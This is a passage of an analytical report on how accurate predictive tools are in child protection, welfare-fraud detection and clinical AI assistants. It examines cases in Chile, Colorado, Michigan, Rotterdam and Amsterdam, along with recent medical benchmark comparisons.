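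Before starting, the researchers decided that a model would succeed if its *average precision* reached 0.65. This measure is the average of the PPVs recorded each time the cut-off is loosened enough to catch one more true case. A model that guessed would score about the base rate, which was 2% to 7% for seven of the eight outcomes. According to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021), none of the 24 models reached 0.65. Ten had an AUROC above 0.65, but the researchers dismissed this as an "easy win" because it mostly reflected children who were plainly not at risk.

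Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four out of five children who went on to have the outcome, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. For an outcome with a base rate of 5%, flags that are right four times in ten are still eight times as accurate as picking children at random. The missed cases are worse, because a social worker who took the absence of a flag as reassurance would be wrong about most of the children in danger. Adding text improved some models and worsened others. Michael Sanders, one of the researchers, thought staff turnover and changing practice made written records an unstable guide.

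The threshold was also absolute, so it could show that the models fell short of a standard the researchers considered low, but not whether they did better or worse than a social worker or a short checklist.

Xantura, which sells predictive systems to English councils, objected that the study had used only social-care records. In *Data sharing, supported by machine learning, can deliver better outcomes*, its chief executive, Shafiq, said that school attendance, exclusions, youth offending and information about the wider family made a large difference. One Xantura model predicts which children on protection plans will enter care in the next six to 12 months. Shafiq said it does this "accurately more than 80% of the time" and identifies 77% of cases.

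The 80% could be the PPV, which would make the model excellent, or it could be overall accuracy, in which case the PPV would be only about 30% if 10% of the children enter care. Shafiq acknowledged that the figures could not be compared directly with the study's, because the outcomes differed. Sanders had asked anyone who said such models worked to publish their performance openly, and two percentages without a base rate don't meet that request.

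Xantura's record in Hackney, London, is also disputed. Community Care reported that the council dropped the company's system in late 2019 because it did not "realise the expected benefits". Shafiq said that the work ended in 2017 and that the models had performed well, but that wider problems had kept the council from using them properly.

A much larger experiment suggests that more data and cleverer methods don't always help. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how about 4,200 American families would be faring when a child reached 15. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables, which researchers had collected from the child's birth onwards. The six outcomes included school grades, eviction and material hardship. The best models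 explained about a fifth of the variation between families for grades and hardship, and about a twentieth for the other four outcomes. They were barely better than a simple regression with four inputs, much as models of reoffending had improved little once they included age and prior convictions.

Nobody bought the English models or the Challenge entries, and their makers had no contract to protect, so poor purchasing cannot explain their low accuracy. It might explain why an agency would pay for a similar model without first checking how well it predicts. The low accuracy itself seems to come from the records, or from events in a family's life that happen after the model makes its prediction.

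### Chile: choosing the target that was easiest to predict

Chile went much further than the English councils in linking records. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), the audit organisation Eticas describes its 2019–2020 audit of a national model that used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children. The article does not name the country. We can safely infer that the model is Chile's *Sistema Alerta Niñez* (Child Alert System), because the number of variables, the number of children, the five candidate targets and the omission of 16- and 17-year-olds all match the digital-rights group Derechos Digitales's description of that system, which draws on the developers' own report.

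Chile's social development ministry put the work out to tender in September 2018. The only bidder, a joint venture between Adolfo Ibáñez University in Santiago and the commercial arm of Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, won the contract for 159 million pesos (about $231,000), the entire budget. The bidder's experience counted for 60% of the evaluation and its proposed method for 20%. The project leader, Rhema Vaithianathan, had developed similar tools in the United States and spoken at a seminar organised with the ministry while the tender was open.

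The system was meant to find children whose rights were at risk, so that local offices could offer their families help before anything serious happened. There is no direct record of violations of children's rights, so the developers tested five proxies, all involving contact with the state child-protection agency. These ranged from entry into any of its programmes to separation from the family. The models predicted separation best, and the developers based most of their analysis on it.

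Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that the developers chose this target because it was predictable, not because it was closest to the harm. Many children suffer serious abuse without being separated from their families, because the agency has nowhere to place them, a judge decides against it or nobody reports the case. The model would therefore miss some of the children most in need, as the health software did by predicting cost instead of illness. It would favour children who resemble the agency's past cases over those the agency has never noticed.

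The developers checked the scores against death from any cause within two years, an outcome they had not trained the model to predict. For the version trained on all ages, the table shows how many of the children who were later separated, or who died, had scores in the riskiest 5%.

| Age | AUROC for separation | Separated children caught | Children who died caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.94 | 69% | 12% |
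| 4–5 | 0.94 | 69% | 5% |
| 6–13 | 0.95 | 74% | 15% |
| 14–15 | 0.92 | 78% | 25% |

Picking 5% of children at random would catch roughly 5% of the deaths, so for four- and five-year-olds the score did about as well as chance. This is a rough check, because many of these deaths would have come from illness or accidents that no protection agency could foresee. Still, the right-hand column is the only one that doesn't depend on the agency's own decisions, and its results are far weaker than the others.

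The AUROC of 0.94 is also a poor guide to the accuracy of the alerts. Most children never have contact with a protection agency and are easy to rank below those who do, which raises the AUROC. Emergency patients who soon went home had raised the AUROC of Epic's sepsis model in the same way. The system suggested alerts for the top 5% of scores, and the auditors found that this threshold caught 73% of separations. About three children in 1,000 were separated. Of 100,000 children, the system would flag 5,000 and catch 219 of the 300 who were later separated. That is a PPV of 4.4%, or about 22 false alarms for each correct flag.

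Even these figures probably overstate the system's accuracy. Because the local offices aim to prevent harm, the software marks children who are already in the protection agency's network as outside their remit. Yet the accuracy test included these children, and 75 of the 280 variables came from the agency's records of them and their families. When the developers left those variables out, the share of separations caught in the top 5% fell to between 40% and 63%, depending on age. That second test also included children outside the offices' remit.

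The auditors also found that the developers had excluded 16- and 17-year-olds from training and testing, because they would turn 18 before the two-year follow-up ended, and had assumed that they resembled 14- and 15-year-olds. The system also scored children without information about their parents, another group the developers had left out. Scores rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, and a child with a relative who had been through the agency was almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. Eticas concluded that the model worked in practice as a poverty detector. Eticas had raised this concern publicly before the audit, and its article argues for more funding for such audits, but many of its figures agree with those in the developers' report.

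A high score led only to an offer of voluntary help. A case manager tried three times to contact the family, and if it declined, the office moved on to the next name. Twenty-two unnecessary offers may be acceptable for each useful one. The developers used this argument to play down the bias towards poorer families. It is partly convincing, but a family might not feel free to refuse a visit from an office with a list of children at risk.

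More elaborate methods brought little or no improvement over ordinary logistic regression, which had a test AUROC of 0.934 in the all-ages version. The developers chose LASSO, a form of regression that discards inputs which add little, and it reached 0.942. Two machine-learning methods that combine many decision trees reached 0.940 and 0.913.

Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. The auditors released the findings six years later, without naming the country, and could not say whether anyone had acted on their recommendations. They assume the system is still running. Chile's official gazette, the Diario Oficial (2026), refers to a regulation governing a targeting instrument for children at risk, so the general approach has continued, though perhaps with a different model.

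### Colorado: a randomised trial of a similar tool

Vaithianathan and colleagues at Auckland's Centre for Social Data Analytics also built the tool behind the best evidence for prediction in child protection. It estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years of a report, using several hundred facts about the family's past contact with social services. The developers trained it on about 500,000 records from Colorado, and its AUROC was 0.76. That is far below the Chilean model's 0.94, but the task was harder because the tool ranked only children who had already been reported.

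Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed the latest reports and decided which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen half of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The screen also showed the probability behind the score, from under 0.5% for a score of 1 to 48% for a score of 20. For the other families, the team worked as usual. Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. Workers did not have to consult the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of cases where they could see it.

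The trial covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers did not have. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into one index. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

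| Outcome | Visits per child without the tool | Change with the tool | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | – | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

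The fall in injuries amounts to about three fewer admissions per 100 children. The average effect on the harm index is about a ninth of the gap between children who went into foster care during the trial and the others, which was 0.46 standard deviations. The benefit was concentrated among the children who fared worst. The share with extremely high values on the index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

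The evidence is good for this field but not overwhelming. The main result is only just statistically significant, and the result for each kind of visit alone is not. Grimon and Mills had preregistered the six components but not this way of combining them, and when they counted separate visits instead, *p* rose to 0.10. They detected no change in the number of repeat reports or removals. The developers' centre ran the randomisation, and a coding error there required a statistical correction. The study also belongs to a research programme that Vaithianathan co-leads. However, all six components moved in the right direction, and most alternative calculations gave similar results.

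### How a modest score can improve decisions

An agency needs a tool that adds to what staff already know, even if the tool is not accurate on its own. Staff have an advantage over this tool because its score does not take the current allegation into account. In an invented example, a team has 100 reports and can visit 30 families. Twenty families clearly need a visit and 60 clearly don't, which leaves ten visits for 20 doubtful cases. If four of the doubtful cases involve a child in danger, choosing at random would reach two of them on average. Choosing by a score with an AUROC of 0.76 would reach about three with the same number of visits, even though the score could be wrong about most of the children it ranks highly.

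The Colorado teams seem to have gained in a less direct way. They did not investigate more families overall or become more likely to investigate children with high scores, but they chose better among children with similar scores. Children they decided not to visit went on to suffer less harm than equivalent children in the other group. Investigators, who did not have the scores, found injuries in about 11% of the children they were sent to see, up from 6%.

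The meeting notes suggest why. Teams that had the score more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often used words such as "new" and "prior". The score condensed a long file into one number, which may have left teams more time to ask what had changed. For example, a high score might not justify another visit to a family that an investigator saw last month, unless there was also a report of a new adult in the home. Almost all of the measured benefit came from difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

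The researchers do not recommend basing decisions on the score alone. They estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the tool, children would probably have fared no better than when workers used it at their own discretion, and the county would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families.

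Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, from the same developers, since 2016. Its AUROC was 0.72, according to a 2019 county report that Grimon and Mills cite. Unlike Colorado's tool, it came with a rule that required an investigation when a score was above a high threshold. In the Colorado data, such a rule would have helped when workers did not have the tool, because they were missing some badly harmed children with a score of 20. When workers had the tool, the children they passed over at that score fared only slightly worse than average, so a mandate would have added investigations for little gain. Before-and-after studies of tools like these have found smaller racial gaps in how agencies intervene, but less clear effects on children's welfare.

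The Colorado tool cost about $280,000 over two years, less than Illinois paid for Rapid Safety Feedback, and $15,000 a year after that. It outperformed the county's own staff working as usual, the baseline that matters most to the county, but it has not yet been tested against a cheaper alternative. Most of its predictive power comes from the family's earlier contact with child protection, which workers could already look up, and Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any prominent reminder of that history would have helped. A trial could settle this by showing some teams the score and others a plain count of previous reports.

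## Fraud detection: Michigan, Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Benefit fraud should be easier to detect than child abuse, because an agency can check a claim against wage records, bank statements and addresses. But a mismatch shows only that one of the records may be wrong. Fraud also requires intent, and mismatches can occur because people misread forms, employers report wages late or agencies lose data. Somebody has to find out what happened before accusing anyone. Michigan used software to make accusations automatically, while Rotterdam and Amsterdam used it to choose whom staff should investigate.

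### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into a fraud finding

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went online in 2013 and cost $47 million. Contractors including FAST Enterprises and SAS Institute helped build it for the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. Claimants who later sued described a process with four steps:

1. MiDAS compared what a claimant had told the agency with wage reports from employers, and a mismatch opened a fraud case. If an employer had reported only the total pay for a quarter, the software could spread that total evenly over the weeks of the quarter.
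2. The system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which asked whether the person had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. They had ten days to reply.
3. If no reply arrived in time, or if certain answers pointed to fraud, the system issued a finding of fraud.
4. The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, with interest, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

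Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other nine. Her employer correctly reports $5,200. The system spreads this over the whole quarter as $400 a week, so she appears to have worked while claiming benefits. She has found another job by the time the questionnaire arrives and never sees it. The system then treats her failure to reply as evidence that she meant to deceive.

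MiDAS also often accused people without all the information it needed. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, documents obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a major fault in importing data into the system as the cause.

Some claimants learned from a bill that they had been accused of fraud. Theresa Martin, who had collected benefits while underemployed in 2013, told Northern Express that the state's letter demanded almost $9,000. The state later cleared her.

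### What Michigan's own reviews found

MiDAS applied fixed rules and did not estimate a probability, but it still classified people as fraudsters or not, so a reviewer can calculate its PPV. The state reviewed the system's decisions only afterwards. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency first re-examined 22,427 cases the computer had decided alone and found no fraud in 20,965 of them. This is the source of the widely quoted 93% error rate and implies a PPV of about 7%.

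The agency then widened the review to findings in which staff had played some part. By August 2017 it had covered more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The combined figure hides a large difference between the two groups:

| | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
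| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Share upheld (PPV) | 15% | 56% |

Accusations that involved staff are the natural baseline for automated ones, because the agency would otherwise have relied on its staff. MiDAS did very badly by that standard, since an accusation was nearly four times as likely to stand if an employee had worked on the case.

The comparison is imperfect because the computer selected the cases in both columns, and staff may have handled more of those in which the claimant replied, which are easier to decide correctly. The division between the columns also changed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported just over 20,000 fully automated cases and roughly 28,000 with some staff involvement. Because the review covered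 people who had not appealed, it left out those who had appealed and won. These caveats don't make the results in the left-hand column acceptable, and those in the right-hand column are also poor. The agency wrongly accused 44 people in every 100 even when an employee was involved, so it did not supervise its software properly.

The figures also don't show how much fraud MiDAS missed, because nobody reviewed the claims it hadn't flagged. But the agency could easily have discovered the false accusations. If an employee had checked 100 of the automated findings in the first month, they would probably have found that about 85 were wrong.

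### Refunds, lawsuits and the question of motive

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015 and left the decision to trained staff. A settlement of a federal lawsuit made that change binding, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The state also began refunding $20.8 million. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought damages for harm that refunds do not repair. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek such damages for violations of the state constitution. The state agreed that October to settle the case for $20 million.

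Some critics suspect that the false accusations served a purpose. The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service. Steve Gray, who exposed the false findings as an advocate for claimants and later ran the agency, pointed to the fall in the share of jobless people who qualified for benefits, from 40% to 27% by 2019. He told Bridge Michigan that such a low rate "was baked into the system". However, Michigan had passed laws restricting eligibility two years before MiDAS started, and they would have lowered the share under any software. The growing fund gave the agency a reason not to look closely at its accusations, but it doesn't show that anyone designed the system to make false ones.

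### California's suspended claims

California made a similar mistake faster. In December 2020 its Employment Development Department hired Thomson Reuters to give existing claims a fraud score, and it used those scores to suspend 1.1 million claims without warning. At least 600,000 of them were legitimate, according to *The 2022-23 Budget* by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's fiscal adviser. Claimants had to prove their identity through a private service, ID.me, or lose their accounts permanently, according to CalMatters' *How California mistreated its working families* (2022). Even if everyone who failed to do so was a fraudster, the PPV was at most about 45%, and some honest people presumably gave up. Scores that are right almost half the time may be good enough for deciding whom to ask for identification, but they are a poor basis for stopping people's income before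 asking. The California State Auditor (2021) found that the department did not measure the effectiveness of any of its fraud tools, so it could not have known how good the scores were.

### Rotterdam's model against random selection

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and periodically checks whether they still qualify. The city told the Dutch government that it could not check everyone within a year or two, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP)* (2022), a record of a minister's answers to parliament. From 2017 it therefore used a model to help choose whom to check. The city first built the model with the consulting firm Accenture, and its own staff took over development in 2018. Unlike MiDAS, the model could not find anyone guilty, because an employee always carried out the investigation. It could still harm the people it selected, since some investigators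 searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who was living in a home.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code from the city, which also disclosed the training data by accident. The model combined 500 small decision trees into a score between 0 and 1. It ranked all recipients by score, and the city investigated the top 1,000 each year on average.

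The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language and the length of a person's last relationship. Fifty-four of them recorded caseworkers' subjective judgments, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED and Lighthouse article carried by the Pulitzer Center. Some of the inputs had lost their meaning by the time they reached the model. In one field the software recorded any comment as 1 and a blank as 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect on a score as "shows no desire to achieve results". Half the people in the data had a language code of 0, and the city didn't know what that meant.

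All this information produced a small gain. Rotterdam's internal evaluation found the model 50% more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule. If "50% more accurate" refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, the model would have raised that share from 21% to about 32%. In 1,000 investigations, the city would find about 315 violations instead of 210, and would investigate the other 685 people without finding any. The whole population included about 6,300 rule-breakers, so these investigations would catch 5% of them, compared with 3.3% under random selection.

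The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell looked at the curve behind the model's AUROC and called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems slightly harsh given the estimate above, because finding an extra 105 violations a year is worth something to a city. But random selection is about the weakest baseline there is. It costs nothing to develop, treats everyone alike and gives an unbiased estimate of how common violations are. A system with 315 inputs should beat it by a wide margin to justify the cost and intrusion.

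Rotterdam had stronger baselines available, because it also investigated people through anonymous tips and thematic checks, such as looking at every man in one postcode. Comparing the hit rates of these methods with the model's would have shown whether the model added anything to ordinary practice. In 2021, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), a report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms outperformed older methods. It also found that the city had no complete list of its algorithms and that nobody had overall responsibility for them. It warned that the fraud model could produce biased results by using low literacy, which can stand in for a migrant background. The city accepted all six recommendations and suspended the model that year.

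### How past investigations distort the labels

The training data help explain why the model achieved so little with so much information. They covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The fraud label included honest mistakes, such as failing to report a change in circumstances on time. About half of the people in the training data had that label, compared with 21% in the random sample.

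A model that only ranks people is damaged when the way a city chooses whom to check leads it to find fraud at different rates in different groups. Inflating the share of fraud cases equally in every group does not necessarily ruin such a model. Researchers call the records from these checks *selective labels* because they exist only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected. Courts have the same problem with defendants whom no judge released.

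In a hypothetical city, 20% of both the men and the women on welfare have broken a rule. The city checks 500 men at random and finds 100 violations. It also checks 500 women whom neighbours have reported, and finds 250 violations because half of the tips are right.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True share who broke a rule | 20% | 20% |
| How the city chose whom to check | At random | Tips |
| People checked | 500 | 500 |
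| Violations found | 100 | 250 |
| Share in the training file | 20% | 50% |

A model trained on this file predicts that women are two and a half times as likely as men to break the rules. The tips explain the entire difference, but the file doesn't record them. When the model ranks all recipients, investigators who follow its ranking visit women nobody has complained about. They find violations in 20% of these cases, the same rate as with random selection.

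Testing the model on held-back records from the same file would not expose the error. The women in those records also came from tips, so the test would have the same distortion as the training data. Sex alone would achieve an AUROC of about 0.66 on the held-back records but 0.5 among all recipients.

Adding new investigations to the file each year can help or hurt. Investigations of women chosen by the model would find violations in only 20% of cases, which would gradually lower women's scores. But if the city stops checking a group, it gets no new records that could correct that group's score. Checking some people at random every year prevents this. Rotterdam did carry out random checks, so it could have tested the model on those cases alone, a smaller but much fairer sample.

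Lighthouse could not establish how far this happened in Rotterdam, because the city would not reveal who had received which label or how it had chosen them. The evidence of gaps in the file is clearer. It included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. Age was nevertheless the most important input, and younger people got higher scores. For the youngest recipients, the model was largely extrapolating from very few cases.

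Lighthouse also scored everyone in the file twice, changing only their command of Dutch. With poor Dutch, they were about 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group as with good Dutch. This shows that the model relied heavily on language. The journalists could not compare violation rates between the groups, so they could not tell whether actual violations justified that reliance. Julia Dressel, whose two-input formula had matched COMPAS, argued in the WIRED article that the model turned honest mistakes into an association between poor Dutch and fraud. That fits the city's explanation that many violations come from a reporting rule that recipients don't understand. Sending recipients a letter in plain language, or in Arabic, might prevent more of these violations than investigating them.

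### Smart Check's design and bias tests

Amsterdam knew about these problems when it designed Smart Check, starting in 2019. City staff built the model with some paid advice from the consulting firm Deloitte, so it was not strictly a procured system. It is still a useful comparison because no supplier was hiding or selling the model.

Smart Check screened new welfare applications, which caseworkers had previously screened by hand. The caseworkers had sent suspicious applications to the investigations department, which found no wrongdoing in more than half of those cases, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted the model to flag fewer applicants while finding a higher share of applications with errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

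The model used 15 inputs, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so the problem of selective labels recurred. The labels recorded whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation.

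Many cities would have stopped testing there. Amsterdam ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. It then compared groups by the share of all applicants whom the model had wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports later obtained results for the original model that show how much the choice of measure matters:

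| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The first, second and fourth rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The third suggests the opposite, since a flag was more likely to be wrong for a Dutch applicant. Both patterns can occur together because the groups' base rates differ. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in these records and 60% of the others counted as worth investigating. With base rates that far apart, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise all the measures at once. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations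 evenly.

The same arithmetic shows that, bias aside, the model was only modestly better than random selection. Its flags were correct for 60% of the Dutch applicants it selected and 67% of the non-Dutch. Random selection from the same records would have been correct for about 47% and 60%. The PPVs look respectable mainly because so many of the cases in the records were worth investigating.

On the city's measure, the original model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than those with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The team ran the same test on its caseworkers and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

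To correct the model, the team *reweighted* its training data. It gave more weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had been fine and to Western applicants whose applications had not, and less weight to the reverse cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between foreign nationality and a suspicious application, and the difference in wrongful flags largely disappeared. However, parents did worse relative to people without children than they had before, which the city had not tested for.

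By now, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city wrote that the model could judge better than a member of staff which applications deserved investigation.

The Participation Council, whose 15 members represent welfare recipients, had persuaded the city to drop age and several other inputs, but in March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening every applicant with an algorithm was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that would apply even to an accurate model.

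### The live pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model over a few months, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city had decided in advance to test whether the model treated groups fairly and whether it found problem applications better than caseworkers did, and the model failed both tests.

| | Earlier tests | Live pilot |
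|---|---|---|
| Finding applications worth investigating | 20% more accurate than caseworkers | No better than caseworkers |
| Number of applicants flagged | Fewer expected | More than under the existing method |
| Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | Equally likely to be wrongly flagged | Dutch more likely to be wrongly flagged |
| Women and men | Men more likely to be wrongly flagged | Women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged |

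Accounts differ on how the model was compared with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would have left only their earlier record for comparison. That would be weaker evidence, because the applications may have changed in the meantime. In both accounts, the promised improvement had disappeared.

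The rise in flags probably came from the model's training data and its fixed cut-off. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data tends to give high scores, and Smart Check flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. Rotterdam avoided this problem by ranking people and taking the top 1,000. Lighthouse points out that Amsterdam could have flagged fewer people by raising its cut-off. That would not have improved the model's ranking.

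The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 100 people in the pilot, and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% difference would mean 55 women and 45 men, a split that often occurs by chance. The applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier tests, and reweighting old records cannot guarantee fairness among new people. The team's request for about 12 more months to refine and retest the model was reasonable, but it would have subjected more real applicants to a system that had not shown any benefit.

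In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, Amsterdam's head of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city put the total cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Rotterdam used its model for about four years, and Michigan's ran without active human oversight for nearly two, while the state sent tens of thousands of false accusations. Smart Check was probably no more accurate than Rotterdam's model. Amsterdam found this out after 1,600 applications because it had measured its caseworkers first, decided what would count as success and checked the flags on current cases. The consequence-free tests were not enough, because the corrected model passed them.

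After Amsterdam stopped the pilot, applicants went back to being screened by caseworkers, even though the city's analysis had found caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the model had wrongly flagged in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, described the outcome as "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

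## Language-model products compared with general models

Hospitals, law firms and city governments also buy products built on large language models. These products typically add a search of selected documents and standing instructions to a model that another company trained. The natural baseline is a general model such as ChatGPT, which anyone can use cheaply. If ChatGPT answers doctors' questions as well as a specialist assistant does, a hospital that buys the assistant is, much like a court that buys COMPAS, paying for a product that performs no better than a cheap alternative.

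The best evidence comes from medicine, but the results conflict. In the summer of 2026, three research teams compared clinical assistants with general models. The general models performed better in one comparison, and the clinical assistants performed better in the other two.

### The NYU test and OpenEvidence's reply

OpenEvidence is a search aid that answers clinicians' questions with references to medical research (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026, *OpenEvidence*). UpToDate Expert AI is a rival from Wolters Kluwer Health. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared both with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 questions. The team at NYU Langone Health used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 for the final version, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026.

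Clinical products did worse than general models on all three sets of questions in a comparison described by Palmer (2026) in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*. The first two sets had 1,000 questions in total. Half were multiple-choice items from MedQA, which is based on licensing exams, and half came from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations released by OpenAI, for which AI models score the answers. The final version of the comparison added 100 questions that NYU doctors had put to the hospital's own version of GPT. Three doctors from a panel of 12 rated each answer to these added questions without knowing which system had written it.

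OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It argued that general models had been trained on the public questions and answers, and that HealthBench rewards style. It said that in one case, leaving out a particular email header had made its score 20% worse. It also accused the researchers of a conflict of interest, saying they had asked to use its system in NYU's in-house medical AI and been refused. The senior author, Eric Oermann, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results.

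The complaint about leaked answers is reasonable, and the journal's reviewers had raised a related concern. But leaked answers can't explain the result on the 100 NYU questions, which were never public. The complaint is also somewhat inconsistent with OpenEvidence's advertising. Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering* that the company announced in 2025 that its AI had scored 100% on the US medical licensing exam.

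The 100 questions have a different weakness because they came from people using GPT. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's doctors tended to ask it short questions. Doctors who use OpenEvidence may ask other kinds of questions.

### A second test, on OpenEvidence's questions

Three days after the NYU paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June. Doctors in the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers to each question and said which was better.

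The main measure was the percentage of comparisons that a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence's largest lead, +39, was for source quality. GPT-5.5 probably scored lower because its answers were short. Its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, and it roughly broke even on accuracy when its answer was longer. OpenEvidence stayed ahead regardless of which answer was longer.

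None of the researchers had ties to OpenEvidence, and Feng analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which. But the company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 149 completed the evaluation. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. The account holders favoured OpenEvidence more strongly, but the other doctors also preferred it.

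Doctors in Feng and colleagues' study also rated OpenEvidence more accurate on 187 HealthBench questions (+14). In the NYU study, which used AI models as judges, OpenEvidence scored lower than the general models on questions from the same source. The change of judges may explain part of the reversal, but two of the three general models were also newer versions, and the doctors were self-selected. AI judges are inconsistent. On one set of diagnostic cases in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), GPT-5 gave answers an average score of 59%, while doctors gave them 74%. That study found that models did not systematically favour their own answers, but Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 markedly favoured its own.

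### Severe errors in specialist consultations

The third comparison, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), built a test from 100 written consultations in which doctors at Stanford had asked a specialist for advice, so its questions came from neither side's users. The test also included 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the advice. A panel of 29 doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, by how much harm would result from wrongly taking or omitting each one. An AI grader then matched each system's advice to those ratings.

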